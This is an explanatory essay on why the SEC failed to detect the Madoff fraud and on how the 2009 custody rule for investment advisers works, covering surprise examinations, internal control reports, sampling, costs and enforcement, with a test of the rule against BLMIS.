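The assistant director in charge asked Barclays Capital in New York about trades for certain feeder funds. Erin Ashley, its director of compliance, replied that BLMIS had opened an account there in February 2005 but had no relevant activity in March. Ashley added that a Madoff affiliate had a trading relationship with Barclays's British arm.

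The reply did not prove that the trades were fake, because it covered only one month at one American company. The assistant director assumed that Madoff had traded through the foreign firm, according to extracts from OIG-509 in Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC's Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure*. That was possible, and a letter to London would have settled it, but nobody at the SEC followed up. The examiners did not recall seeing the reply.

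SEC enforcement staff later made a better request. In a letter headed *Certain Hedge Fund Trading Practices*, they asked for statements since January 2005 for all of BLMIS's Barclays accounts worldwide, but they still did not verify the trading.

In 2006, during the enforcement investigation that followed Markopolos's third submission, SEC staff asked NASD whether Madoff held any options on a particular date. NASD reported that he held none. He might have been out of the market that day or traded privately. The staff could have tested the first possibility by asking about more dates, but according to Kotz, they did nothing further with the answer.

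In 2006, SEC staff believed that Madoff had bought options privately from the Royal Bank of Scotland (RBS) in Edinburgh. RBS usually asked a customer's permission before releasing trading records, so it drafted a letter to Madoff. On 27 July the enforcement attorney told RBS that the staff had decided not to pursue the request for now, and asked it not to send the letter. RBS could have told the SEC whether it had ever sold Madoff an option, and a refusal of permission from Madoff would also have been informative.

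The staff also wanted records from UBS in Zurich. UBS answered that Swiss law prevented it from providing them, and the attorney did not pursue the request. An SEC log entry from June shows that UBS offered data on shares moving in and out of a Madoff account at DTC. In July the attorney told UBS that what it had sent was not the data the staff wanted.

Madoff testified to the SEC's enforcement staff on Friday 19 May 2006. He said the trades for all his advisory clients cleared through his account at DTC, which kept those clients' positions separate, and he gave the staff the account number. He expected the SEC to phone DTC on Monday morning, and later told Kotz, "I thought it was the end game, over." On Monday the attorney instead phoned Madoff to ask for a list of his other clients and an explanation of some options trades.

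The SEC could have taken a single feeder fund's statement, picked a few stocks and asked DTC whether BLMIS had at least that many shares. DTC would not have needed to confirm individual trades, because a firm's total holding of a stock at DTC should be at least as large as any one client's. Madoff could not then have claimed that the shares were somewhere else, because he had just testified that they were at DTC.

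FTI made this comparison after the collapse. It checked feeder funds' holdings on 26 January 2005 against BLMIS's positions at DTC, and one fund's trades over a few days that March against the trades BLMIS had actually cleared and settled. The SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009) concludes that a similar analysis by the examiners would have raised a significant red flag, and that further inquiry would probably have exposed the fraud.

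According to Daily Maverick's *Bernie Madoff to SEC* (2009), Madoff himself told Kotz's investigators that the first step in uncovering a Ponzi scheme is to check the firm's accounts with the central clearing house.

### Why nobody finished the job

Most of the people the SEC assigned to Madoff were inexperienced, and they planned their work badly. Both the Washington and New York examinations focused on front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its customers' orders to profit from the price change. Markopolos had suggested in 2001 that Madoff might be earning real profits this way. But he had also calculated that knowing about an order up to 15 minutes early was worth at most 12 cents a share, which he thought far too little to explain the returns.

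The complaints that prompted these examinations had questioned whether Madoff was trading at all, but examiners looked for front-running, which he could have done only if he was trading. Senator Christopher Dodd thought supervisors had told their staff to look only for frauds they understood, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Oversight of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Failure* (2010).

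The two offices did not know about each other's examinations. The New York team learned of Washington's when Madoff mentioned that Washington already had the information they were requesting. Both teams discovered that his secretive client business was making much more money than his famous market-making business, but neither was concerned. The New York examiners believed they might face legal liability if they contacted the feeder funds.

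The enforcement staff had similar trouble. Two days before Madoff's testimony, they called a senior NASD official with what he considered "extremely basic questions" about options. He advised them to do more homework first, but they went ahead on schedule. They mostly investigated whether Madoff should register as an adviser and whether the feeder funds were telling their investors enough about him. These were real legal questions, but the answers would have mattered little if the assets did not exist.

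The staff caught Madoff in contradictions but usually asked him to explain them. In June 2006, for example, he disclosed 86 more client accounts and said that only five used his main strategy. The attorney noted that this seemed correct because the options trading data showed positions in only those five. The data evidently came from BLMIS, so the attorney had established only that Madoff's story matched his own records.

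Disbelief also played a part. After leaving office, Kotz told Federal News Network that SEC staff "just never believed" Madoff would run a Ponzi scheme. Madoff had served on SEC advisory committees, knew some of the agency's officials and was already rich. Many private firms studied the same red flags and decided against investing, even though they could not compel him to answer questions. Their decision was easier, because an investor can turn down a manager on suspicion alone. The SEC needs evidence to bring a case, but it had the power to get that evidence.

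Kotz looked for corruption and did not find it. Eric Swanson, an SEC assistant director, had a relationship with Madoff's niece Shana and later married her. Kotz found no sign that the relationship had influenced the examinations, that any staff who worked on them had improper ties to the family, or that senior officials had interfered. The unsent letters and forgotten replies in the record are consistent with incompetence.

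Lack of money is a weaker explanation. Khuzami and Walsh (2009) asked Congress for more resources in *Testimony Concerning the SEC's Failure*, noting that the SEC had about 790 examiners for roughly 11,300 advisers, 8,000 mutual funds and 5,000 broker-dealers. This helps explain why many firms went years without a visit, but BLMIS received several, and a request to DTC would have cost almost nothing. Senator Richard Shelby argued at the same hearing that the SEC did not know how to use the information and resources it already had, which was true in Madoff's case.

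### How the examinations helped Madoff

When potential investors hesitated, Madoff told them that the SEC had examined his firm. Kotz found that this encouraged more people and institutions to invest. An investor who heard that the SEC had found no fraud would naturally assume that it had checked whether the securities existed.

The SEC did not intend its examinations as endorsements. When the enforcement investigation closed, Madoff had his lawyer ask whether it was "done". The SEC attorney answered that the closing letter was not a stamp of approval, but that the agency had no plans to continue. Investors did not hear that conversation, and the failed examinations hurt them more than no examinations would have, by making a false record look tested.

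### What the SEC changed

Kotz's office followed OIG-509 with separate recommendations for examiners and enforcement staff. The SEC's examination office accepted all 37 recommendations in the September 2009 report on examinations. Under them, the examination office was to review tips within 30 days, begin any resulting examination within 60, and have half its staff earn a relevant professional qualification within three years.

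The most important recommendation was to require examiners to verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. The SEC Office of Inspector General also wanted examiners to have direct access to industry regulators' databases, so they would not have to write a letter and wait for a reply. Kotz was considering a policy on which kinds of information enforcement staff should confirm with bodies such as FINRA, DTC and the Chicago options exchange.

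By the time of the Senate hearing, the SEC had begun to change its practice. Khuzami and Walsh, who ran enforcement and examinations respectively, testified that examiners now had to use third-party verification routinely, contacting custodians, trading counterparties and customers "as appropriate", which left some room for judgment. The SEC was also training examiners to verify customer assets and had begun reviewing custody practices at some firms.

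Checking a sample of trades would have worked very well on BLMIS, because nearly everything on its statements was false. It is less reliable against a smaller fraud. If a firm invents one trade in ten, a random sample of 20 trades will contain only real ones about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12). Examiners also have to visit the firm, and the SEC's adviser examiners never visited Madoff's after he registered as an adviser in 2006.

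The SEC had 790 examiners, too few to visit every firm each year. In May 2009 it proposed requiring surprise examinations of all advisers with custody of client assets.

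## The 2009 custody rule: who has custody and where assets must be kept

The SEC's proposal would have sent outside accountants to about 9,575 advisers a year, and the advisers would have paid them to do some of the checking. Only about 190 advisers had undergone a surprise examination in 2008. Mary Schapiro, who had succeeded Cox as chairman, said the agency was "trying to leverage third-party resources", according to InvestmentNews' *SEC set to issue post-Madoff audit rule changes for investment advisers* (2009).

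The SEC adopted and explained a narrower version, rule 206(4)-2, in release IA-2968 on 30 December 2009. The rule took effect in March 2010. It treats a registered adviser's custody of client assets as fraud unless the adviser meets certain conditions, even if the adviser steals nothing and no client loses money.

### When an adviser has custody

The 2009 rule keeps the basic definition of custody from 2003, which covers any authority to obtain possession of client assets. A general power of attorney usually gives an adviser custody, because the adviser can use it to withdraw the client's money. So does being a trustee, the general partner of a partnership or the managing member of a limited liability company, since these positions give the adviser legal ownership of the assets or access to them. The adviser has custody even if it never uses this authority. Authority to trade still does not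 count as custody on its own.

The main addition in 2009 was a provision on assets held by related firms, which the definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2007) did not mention. SEC staff had previously told some advisers that a sister company's custody would not count as theirs if the two companies operated separately. Under the new rule, an adviser has custody if a "related person" holds client assets in connection with the adviser's services. A related person is anyone who controls the adviser, is controlled by it, or shares a controlling owner with it. Owning 25% of a company's voting shares normally counts as control.

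If a bank owns an advisory firm and holds the shares of the firm's clients, the advisory firm has custody of those shares under the rule, even if none of its employees can access them. The SEC reasoned that an adviser may have enough influence over a related firm to gain access to the assets. The advisory firm does not have custody of any shares the bank holds on which the firm gives no advice.

Many cases are less obvious, and the SEC's *Staff Responses to Questions About the Custody Rule* (2017) works through dozens of them:

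- An adviser with the password to a client's pension account has custody if the password lets it withdraw money or send it to an account that is not in the client's name. If the password only lets it change the investments, it does not.
- An adviser can move money between a client's own accounts without having custody, as long as the client has authorised this in writing and identified the accounts to the custodian that sends the money.
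- An adviser whose employee is a client's trustee generally has custody too. There is an exception for an employee who got the job through family or friendship, but a friendship that grew out of years of advising the client does not qualify.
- An adviser that receives a client's securities by mistake has three business days to return them to the sender. Forwarding them to the client's custodian might seem more helpful, but it generally breaks the rule.

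An adviser can have custody without knowing it. A client's contract with a custodian may let the adviser withdraw money, even if the adviser never asked for that power or saw the contract. In 2018 SEC staff said they would not recommend action against an adviser in this position unless it had recommended, requested or required the custodian. By then the staff's list of questions about the rule had grown to 68, and compliance experts still found the rule complicated, according to InvestmentNews' *Even after SEC's additional guidance, custody remains complicated rule for investment advisers* (2018).

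### Where the assets must be kept

An adviser with custody must keep client assets with a qualified custodian. The SEC (2011) lists four kinds: banks and insured savings associations, registered broker-dealers, futures brokers (for a limited range of assets), and foreign financial institutions that keep customers' assets apart from their own. The custodian must hold the assets either in a separate account for each client or in accounts that contain only the assets of that adviser's clients.

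This requirement has a few exceptions. A mutual fund's transfer agent can hold the fund's shares, since it already keeps the register of owners. An adviser also does not need a qualified custodian for certain private securities that are recorded only in the issuer's books and transferable only with the consent of the issuer or its other investors. These securities are hard to steal, but clients also have difficulty confirming that they exist. The SEC therefore ended an exemption that had let accountants leave them out of surprise examinations.

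The rule covers only funds and securities, so an adviser that also manages a client's paintings does not have to keep them with a qualified custodian.

### Statements and the adviser's inquiry

The custodian's quarterly statement to each client must list the cash and securities in the account and every transaction during the period. The rule ended advisers' option to send their own statements instead, and a few commenters objected because some clients valued privacy. The American Bar Association's securities committee argued that confidentiality agreements with custodians would be inadequate and possibly very costly, but the SEC noted that the committee had offered no support for this. After the recent frauds, the SEC thought clients would benefit much more from getting statements directly from the custodian than from the extra privacy.

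The rule applies to advisers, so they must have a reasonable basis, "after due inquiry", for believing that the custodian sends the statements. The SEC did not prescribe a method, but said it would be enough for the custodian to give the adviser a copy of each statement it had sent the client. Some firms asked whether they could look up the statements on the custodian's website instead. The SEC said no, because that shows only that a statement is available, not that the client has received it.

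Due inquiry mostly catches honest mistakes, such as a custodian having an old address for a client. A dishonest adviser can lie about having inquired. The SEC also suggested that an adviser's compliance officer compare the custodian's client addresses with the adviser's own. This could expose an employee who was diverting statements to hide a theft, but it would help little if the firm's owner were the thief.

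An adviser that opens a custodial account for a client must promptly tell the client in writing who the custodian is, where it is and how it holds the assets. If the adviser also sends the client statements, the notice and every later statement must urge the client to compare the adviser's statements with the custodian's. The May proposal would have required this language in every opening notice. Several commenters pointed out that many advisers send no statements, so their clients would have nothing to compare. The SEC dropped the requirement for those advisers but made the others repeat the language on each statement.

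### Why the SEC did not require an independent custodian

The rule encourages independent custodians but does not require them. An adviser that is also a bank or broker-dealer can still hold the assets it manages, as BLMIS did.

The SEC had asked the public whether it should ban advisers from holding client assets themselves or through a related firm. It acknowledged that this arrangement could be riskier for clients, and several of its recent cases involved advisers that had used it. Some commenters, including the association of state securities regulators, supported a ban, but many more opposed it.

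The main argument against a ban concerned wrap accounts, in which one firm or group provides both advice and brokerage for a single fee. These accounts are popular with smaller investors, whom a ban would have affected most because large institutions often keep their assets at an unrelated bank anyway. The SEC feared that small clients would lose access to wrap accounts, so it called independent custody "a best practice whenever feasible" instead of requiring it.

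The SEC did not estimate how many accounts would disappear or what it would cost to move them, so it is hard to tell how serious the problem was. It did count 396 advisers involved, of which 91 held client assets themselves and 305 used a related firm. It expected the new requirements to persuade 59 of them (15%) to switch to an independent custodian. The other 337 had about 780,000 clients, so a ban would have caused considerable disruption. But the SEC itself expected its encouragement to leave about 85% of these arrangements in place.

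### The internal control report

The SEC did not think a surprise examination was enough for advisers that held client assets themselves. An accountant verifies the assets by asking the custodian what it holds. If the custodian is the adviser or a related firm, the accountant is relying partly on information from the people being examined.

So these advisers must also get an internal control report every year, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on whether the custodian's safeguards are well designed and worked during the year. The accountant looks at how the custodian opens accounts, authorises transactions, records dividends and other income, reports to clients, and compares its records with those of outside depositories.

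On that last point, the final rule was stricter than the proposal. The SEC also required the accountant to verify that client assets are reconciled to a custodian other than the adviser or a related firm, a step that a standard report might not include. The SEC called this "a critical check on potential collusion".

The accountant can do this in two ways. One is to ask an outside custodian such as DTC directly about a sample of the holdings, which would have exposed Madoff. The other is to verify that the data the firm used for its own comparison came from the custodian unaltered. An accountant who used the second method at BLMIS would have had to spot the imitation DTC reports, so asking DTC directly is safer.

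When an adviser or related firm holds the assets, the SEC also requires any accountant who writes the report or conducts the surprise examination to be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) and subject to its regular inspections. The PCAOB oversees the auditors of public companies and regularly inspects only firms that have audited at least one such company in the past three years. Madoff's auditor would have had trouble qualifying because he claimed to do no audits.

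Some commenters objected that the PCAOB did not inspect custody work. The SEC conceded this, but thought accountants whose other audits were under inspection would probably do better work in general. That is plausible, though the SEC offered no evidence for it.

An adviser can avoid the surprise examination, but not the report, if a related firm holds the assets and is "operationally independent". The adviser's creditors must have no claim on the assets, and its staff must have no access to them and no chance to steal them. The staff also cannot hold positions at the related firm, share its offices, or have the same supervisors as the employees there who handle the assets. Under these conditions a theft would usually require people at both firms to conspire, much as it would if the firms were unrelated. The adviser cannot use the exemption if other circumstances compromise that independence,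 such as a married couple running the two firms.

### What changed after 1,300 comment letters

The SEC received more than 1,300 letters about its proposal. About 1,100 were form letters or near copies from smaller advisory firms. Most letters asked the SEC to change the proposal for advisers that had custody only because they deducted their fees from client accounts. The Investment Adviser Association (2009) supported much of the proposal, particularly for advisers that held client assets themselves, but had "serious concerns" about the surprise examination.

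The SEC agreed to exempt advisers from the surprise examination if they have custody only because they can deduct fees from client accounts. Clients can see an excessive fee on the custodian's statement, and the accountant would probably miss it in a surprise examination, which checks whether the assets exist rather than whether the fee is correct. The SEC concluded that the possible losses did not justify the cost of the examination.

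The SEC also let advisers to private funds use an annual audit in place of the examination. These two changes account for most of the drop in the number of advisers subject to the examination, from 9,575 to 1,859. The new count left out about 6,000 advisers who had custody only because they could deduct their fees from client accounts.

| Step in the SEC's estimate | Advisers |
|---|---|
| Had custody for a reason other than fee deduction | 3,689 |
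| Had only registered investment companies as clients | −38 |
| Had only private funds as clients, and the funds had audits | −703 |
| Had private funds among their clients, and needed no examination | −1,030 |
| Would switch to an independent custodian | −59 |
| Still needed a surprise examination | 1,859 |

The final rule still covered nearly ten times as many advisers as had undergone examinations in 2008.

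The SEC turned down other requests. Advisers that served as trustees said they often did so as a favour to existing clients, for little or no extra money, and might stop if they had to pay for an examination. The SEC replied that trustees usually have broad access to a trust's assets, so their clients need the protection. Many commenters also argued that an examination adds little when an independent custodian already sends statements to clients. In response, the SEC cited recent cases of theft from accounts at independent custodians. In one, it alleged that the owner of an advisory firm took more than $400,000 from one client over nearly a year and falsified the client's statements.

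The fee exemption seems right. The examination would have been a poor way to find excessive fees, and thousands of small firms would have had to pay for it. The exemption's weakness is that it depends on clients reading their statements and knowing what the fee should be.

### Objections to the cost

Small advisers feared the examination most. One letter writer claimed it would cost smaller firms 10% of their gross income, and others predicted it would put firms out of business or stop new ones from starting. The fee exemption resolved most of these complaints. The SEC expected its new guidance to accountants to lower the price for small advisers that still needed an examination. It also told its staff to review the effects on smaller firms after the first round of examinations.

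Banks and brokers objected more to the internal control report. SIFMA, a trade association for securities firms, opposed both the report and the surprise examination. Several commenters said the report would duplicate existing rules, since regulators already supervised custodians closely. The SEC replied that no existing rule dealt specifically with the risks of an adviser using itself or a related firm as custodian. It did let accountants reuse work done for other purposes and let several related advisers share one report.

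The SEC estimated that a report would cost $250,000 a year on average. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, put the figure for a hedge fund adviser at about $500,000, and at more than $1 million in some cases. The SEC answered that hedge fund advisers rarely hold client assets themselves, so few would need a report. SIFMA, despite its objections, agreed with the $250,000 figure. The SEC expected accountants to write 252 reports a year, at a total cost of $63 million.

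The SEC estimated that all its changes, including the examinations and paperwork, would cost about $126 million in the first year and slightly less after that. The first-year cost is about $132 for each of the 956,000 clients whose assets the accountants would cover. The SEC said the benefits were hard to quantify and did not estimate them.

Madoff's clients lost about $20 billion of principal, nearly 160 times the rule's annual cost, so preventing one fraud of that size every century and a half would save investors roughly what the rule costs. But most frauds are much smaller. The other recent cases the SEC cited mostly involved between a few hundred thousand dollars and $23 million, and the rule would have to stop several of the largest of these every year to pay for itself.

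### What three advisers must do

Suppose one adviser manages portfolios held at an unrelated brokerage and deducts its fees from them. A second is the general partner of a private fund that keeps its assets at an unrelated bank. A third is a broker-dealer that holds its own advisory clients' assets.

| | Deducts fees | Runs an audited private fund | Is its own custodian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why it has custody | It can withdraw money from client accounts | It has legal access to the fund's assets | It holds the assets |
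| What clients or investors receive | Quarterly statements from the brokerage | Audited accounts once a year | Quarterly statements from the adviser |
| Surprise examination | No | No | Yes |
| Internal control report | No | No | Yes |

An adviser that deducts fees must make due inquiry about the brokerage's statements. The SEC also suggested that the adviser test a sample of its fee calculations and have different people prepare and check the bills. If a few clients also let the adviser write cheques on their accounts, it needs a surprise examination for those accounts, but the SEC's staff have said that it can still use the exemption for the other accounts.

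The fund's adviser must have the fund's accounts audited by an accountant who is subject to PCAOB inspection, and must send the audited accounts to every investor within 120 days of the end of the fund's financial year. The adviser must also get a final audit when the fund closes. Sending the accounts only to other funds that the adviser controls does not meet these requirements.

The SEC accepted the audit as a substitute for the surprise examination because the auditor verifies that the investments exist, as a surprise examiner would, and also checks their valuation. The adviser knows roughly when the audit will happen, but not which transactions the auditor will test. However, investors in the fund do not get regular statements from the bank. The SEC worried that this left them with too little protection and asked its staff to look for a solution. If the fund stops having audits, its adviser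 needs a surprise examination, and the bank must send every investor a quarterly statement of what the fund owns.

The broker-dealer must do the most. It deducts fees too, but it cannot use the fee exemption because it holds the assets itself. It also cannot avoid the examination by setting up a subsidiary to give the advice if the two still operate as one business. The same accountant can conduct the examination and write the internal control report. A new adviser of this kind gets the report first and has its first examination within six months, so that the examiner can use the report to judge how much to trust the firm's records. Its clients have no outside statement to compare with the adviser's, so they depend on the accountant to find out whether their assets exist.

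## The surprise examination, step by step

Suppose an adviser manages 2,000 client accounts held at an unrelated bank and has a power of attorney over each, so it needs a surprise examination every year. The accountant follows release IA-2969, the SEC's *Commission Guidance Regarding Independent Public Accountant Engagements Performed Pursuant to Rule 206(4)-2* (2010), issued on the same day as the custody rule. The release replaced 1966 guidance that required accountants to verify every client's assets.

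### From the agreement to the filing

The adviser hires and pays the accountant, but the two must sign a written agreement that limits the adviser's control. The accountant chooses the examination date, gives no warning, and reports to both the SEC and the adviser. According to SEC staff, the first examination must begin within six months after an adviser becomes subject to the requirement.

Say the accountant chooses 12 May. The date has to vary from year to year, because an adviser who had stolen $500,000 could otherwise borrow that amount, put it back for the visit and take it out again the next day. But the rule requires one examination per calendar year, so irregular dates can leave long gaps, such as the 23 months between a visit in January one year and one in December the next.

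The accountant asks the adviser for records of all the client assets in the adviser's custody and the names of the custodians. The adviser must also hand over records of accounts that have closed since the last examination or now have a zero balance, because a list of open accounts with money in them would leave out any account that a thief had emptied.

Next, the accountant picks a sample of accounts and gets the history of each one since the last examination, including every purchase, sale, deposit and withdrawal. For each account in the sample, the accountant then normally does three things:

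- ask the bank what the account holds, and whether it is in the client's name or in the adviser's name as agent or trustee for clients
- ask the client to confirm the holdings, and all deposits and withdrawals since the last examination
- compare the replies with the adviser's records.

The accountant needs both replies because the bank and the client know different things. If the adviser used its power of attorney to withdraw $40,000 and recorded it as a payment to the client, the bank's records would match the adviser's, and only the client could tell the accountant that the money never arrived.

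If a client does not answer, the accountant must find other evidence, such as proof that a withdrawal went to an account in the client's name. For private securities that have no custodian, the accountant confirms the holdings with the issuer or the other party to the deal.

The accountant does not have to check what the assets are worth. A law firm told the SEC that valuation went beyond custody, and the SEC agreed. An adviser can therefore pass the examination while telling clients that worthless private shares are worth $1 million, as long as the shares exist.

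An accountant who finds a material discrepancy must notify the SEC's examination office within one business day, by fax or email and then by post. A material discrepancy is a significant breach of the custody rule or of the record-keeping rule for advisers with custody. The short deadline gives the adviser little time to replace missing money or think of an explanation.

The accountant must finish the examination and file Form ADV-E within 120 days of the chosen date, in this example by 9 September. The adviser fills in the form, and the accountant attaches a certificate that describes the work and gives an opinion on whether a qualified custodian held the clients' assets in the right kind of account on 12 May, and whether the adviser had kept proper records since the last examination. Several commenters had asked the SEC for 180 days, while the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment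 managers, wanted 45 to 60.

An adviser with something to hide might dismiss the accountant before the examination is finished. An accountant who is dismissed or resigns has four business days to file a statement explaining any problems with the examination that contributed to the departure. Some firms asked the SEC to keep these statements private, or to waive them when the reason was innocent. The SEC refused, partly because clients who see an adviser frequently change accountants may want to ask why.

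### How an audited fund meets the requirement

A private fund can have a yearly audit instead of a surprise examination. The auditor checks the fund's assets and asks investors to confirm their stakes, so an investor who thinks she has $6 million in the fund can object if its books show only $4 million. The auditor also tests the fund's valuations, income, expenses and any performance fee the adviser has taken.

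A fund that invests in other funds has to wait for their accounts, so SEC staff give its adviser 180 days, instead of the usual 120, to send investors the audited accounts. An adviser that relies on the audit still needs a surprise examination for any clients outside the fund whose assets it can withdraw.

An audit covers more than a surprise examination, but the SEC hears about problems later. The duty to report a material discrepancy to the SEC within one business day comes from the agreement for a surprise examination, so the custody rule does not impose it on a fund's auditor.

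Although these audits are an exception, many investors depend on them. The SEC's *Supporting Statement* (2025) estimates that 2,668 advisers use them for about 56,000 private funds, which have about 2.1 million investors.

### What a sample can find

The SEC left the sample size to the accountant. Suppose 100 of the adviser's 2,000 accounts, or 5%, are false, and the accountant picks 60 at random. Each pick has a 95% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 60 are genuine is about 0.95⁶⁰, or 5%. The accountant therefore has about a 95% chance of picking at least one false account.

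The result depends heavily on how common the false accounts are. These figures assume that the adviser has a large number of accounts.

| Share of accounts that are false | Chance of finding one in 60 checks | Chance of finding one in 300 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 45% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 26% |

A sample of 60 will probably reveal widespread fraud but can easily miss an adviser who steals from one or two clients. This matters less at small firms, where the accountant can check every client. The median adviser undergoing surprise examinations in December 2012 had custody for only 19 clients, according to *Investment Advisers* (2013), a Government Accountability Office study of the custody rule.

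All these figures assume that the accountant detects every false account picked for checking. That happens only if the confirmations bypass the adviser. The adviser might give the accountant an accomplice's address in place of a client's, or offer to collect the replies. If the adviser controls a share *c* of the replies about false accounts, the chance of finding one in 60 checks falls to 1 − (1 − 0.05 × (1 − *c*))⁶⁰.

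| Replies about false accounts that the adviser controls | Chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| None | 95% |
| Half | 78% |
| Nine in ten | 26% |
| All | 0% |

In the last case a bigger sample does not help. The accountant could check all 2,000 accounts and receive 2,000 satisfactory replies.

The adviser could also leave the 100 false accounts off the list. The accountant would then draw the sample from the other 1,900 accounts and find nothing wrong. Several people in the industry raised this weakness with GAO, and one accounting firm said that no test is infallible because the list has to come from the adviser. The SEC's cost estimates also assume that the adviser gives the accountant a list of client contacts, and they allow 0.02 hours, or 72 seconds, per client to prepare it.

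An accountant can reduce the problem when the custodian is independent. In the example, the accountant could ask the bank for the clients' addresses and a list of every account the adviser can withdraw from, then compare these with what the adviser provided. This would expose an account missing from the adviser's list, but not one at a second bank that the adviser never mentioned.

### Costs and coverage

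In April 2013, according to GAO, 1,321 advisers reported having surprise examinations, or 30% of the 4,446 that had custody for reasons other than fee deduction. Another 169 were exempt for at least some clients because a related but operationally independent firm held the assets. Most of the rest probably relied on fund audits.

The SEC counted 1,875 advisers with surprise examinations at the end of 2024, or 24% of the 7,772 that reported custody on the same basis. (It also uses a broader count of 9,210 advisers subject to the rule.)

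Before the SEC adopted the rule, the Investment Adviser Association predicted that an examination would cost each of its members between $20,000 and $300,000, and SIFMA predicted a range of $8,000 to $275,000. Both groups assumed that accountants would still have to verify every client's assets. With sampling, the fees were much lower for the 12 advisers whose actual fees GAO obtained, ranging from $3,500 to $31,000 and averaging about $12,000. GAO chose advisers of fairly typical size within each of four groups, so its figures leave out the largest firms, where an examination can cover more than a million clients.

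The SEC's latest estimates are higher.

| Work | Number per year | Average fee |
|---|---|---|
| Examination where the adviser or a related firm holds the assets | 270 | $183,000 |
| Examination of another adviser with many clients | 114 | $30,000 |
| Examination of another adviser with fewer clients | 1,491 | $15,000 |
| Internal control report | 277 | $366,000 |

These fees total about $177 million a year, of which $75 million is for examinations and $101 million is for internal control reports. Advisers' staff also spend about 102,000 hours a year on the examinations.

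The figures look more precise than they are. The SEC got the fees by adjusting its earlier estimates for inflation, so they are not new evidence of what accountants charge. The SEC's *Proposed Collection; Comment Request; Extension* (2025) acknowledges that the estimates of staff time do not come from a representative survey. GAO's 12 invoices are better evidence of what ordinary advisers pay, though they are few and old.

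In 2009 the SEC expected its new requirements to lead some of the 396 advisers that held client assets themselves or through a related firm to switch to independent custodians. In 2025 it estimated that 386 advisers held assets in this way. Some firms may have switched while others took their place, but the total is about the same as before the rule.

### Enforcement and evidence that examinations work

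In March 2013 the SEC reported that it had found custody problems in more than 140 of its recent examinations of advisers, about a third of the total. It said that some advisers had not realised they had custody of client assets through, for example, their power to write cheques or pay bills for clients. Others had failed to meet the surprise examination requirement, or had mixed clients' assets with their own and their employees' in one account. Some fund advisers had failed to hire an independent accountant or could not show that they had sent the audited accounts to every investor.

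The SEC tends to visit firms it considers risky, so this does not mean a third of all advisers break the rule. Many of the problems sound like carelessness rather than theft.

The SEC still brings cases over missed examinations. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) includes a settlement with an adviser over the custody rule and the adviser's programme for preventing identity theft. Law360's *SEC Fines Fund Adviser Over Outdated ID Theft Program* seems to cover the same case. It reports that the SEC fined a New York adviser $175,000, partly for not submitting some accounts to an outside auditor. The fine is more than 11 times what the SEC estimates a small adviser pays for an examination, although it also covered the identity theft failings.

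There is little evidence on whether surprise examinations catch thieves. SEC staff told GAO that between March 2010 and mid-2013, accountants had found about 100 advisers in material breach of the rule. Roughly 1,300 advisers have examinations each year, so this gives the SEC a useful number of problems to follow up, and its staff use the results to decide which advisers to visit. But their example was an adviser that failed to keep securities with a qualified custodian, and GAO did not report how many of the 100 had stolen anything.

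Deterrence is harder to measure, since a theft that an adviser decides not to commit leaves no record. Many of the people GAO interviewed agreed with the SEC that the examinations help deter fraud, but GAO did not test the claim. SEC staff conceded that a determined thief might not register, might not report having custody, or might never hire an accountant.

Examinations probably deter some employees and owners who are tempted to borrow from a client's account. They probably do much less to deter someone who is already forging every client's records.

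### Testing the rule against BLMIS

If the 2009 rule had been in force earlier, it would have applied to BLMIS by 2006 at the latest, when the firm registered as an adviser. BLMIS could have served as its own qualified custodian, and it already sent clients regular statements, though false ones. The rule's other requirements depended on an accountant.

Suppose an honest accountant had examined 60 BLMIS accounts and relied only on the usual confirmations. The accountant would have asked the custodian, BLMIS, what each account held, and BLMIS would have answered from the same computer that printed the statements. The clients would have confirmed the same holdings from their statements, along with their deposits and withdrawals, which were real. All 120 replies could have matched BLMIS's records even though the holdings in every account were false.

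The trading histories of those 60 accounts might have included sales on weekends or at impossible prices. An alert accountant could have noticed these, but the SEC's guidance does not call for comparing trades with market data.

The SEC added the internal control report to cover this weakness. SEC guidance requires the surprise examiner to read the latest report and consider whether the custodian's information is reliable. If the information may be unreliable, the examiner should consider giving an unfavourable opinion or declining to give any opinion.

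In the outside reconciliation for that report, an accountant who asked DTC directly about even a few of the stocks on clients' statements would probably have exposed the fraud. BLMIS might have tried to pass off its trading business's shares as its clients', so the accountant would have needed to add the firm's own shares to the clients' shares and compare the total with DTC's.

Even at the end of a quarter, when Madoff's clients' statements showed Treasury bills instead of stocks, an accountant who confirmed the total with the banks holding the bills would have found a shortfall. BLMIS owned some Treasury bills, but far fewer than the statements showed.

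BLMIS would have had six months from registration to get its first internal control report. An honest accountant who contacted DTC could therefore have exposed the fraud by the middle of 2007, about a year and a half before it collapsed. The rule would have helped in the earlier decades only if the SEC had required the firm to register sooner.

With a dishonest accountant, the result would have been different.

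| Requirement | With an honest accountant | With a dishonest accountant |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise examination using BLMIS's own confirmations | BLMIS could have passed | BLMIS passes |
| Asking DTC directly | Probably exposes the fraud | The accountant never asks, or lies about the answer |
| Checking that BLMIS's copies of DTC data are genuine | Exposes the fraud if the accountant spots the forgeries | The accountant accepts the forgeries |
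| Reporting a discrepancy within one business day | The SEC finds out almost at once | The accountant reports nothing |

Since one accountant can do both jobs, Madoff would have needed to corrupt only one firm. The main obstacle was PCAOB inspection, which would probably have forced him to replace his auditor, David Friehling, with someone who had other audits under inspection and more to lose. Finding a dishonest replacement would have been harder than keeping Friehling, but the inspectors did not look at custody work, so the replacement might have lasted for years.

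Such a failure had already happened under the rules for broker-dealers. Before 2009, most broker-dealers had to count their securities every quarter and get outside confirmation of any held elsewhere, as the SEC noted in adopting the custody rule. An independent accountant had to report on whether they complied. These requirements covered much of what an accountant would have needed to check at BLMIS, but Friehling signed without doing the work.

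The custody rule did not require DTC to send its figures to the SEC or to clients, so a dishonest accountant could still hide from them what the figures showed. Someone else would have had to ask DTC, most obviously the SEC's own examiners. The rule gave the examiners better information about which advisers held their clients' assets, but they still had to choose the right firm and ask DTC for its figures.

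## Where separate custodians and outside checks have failed

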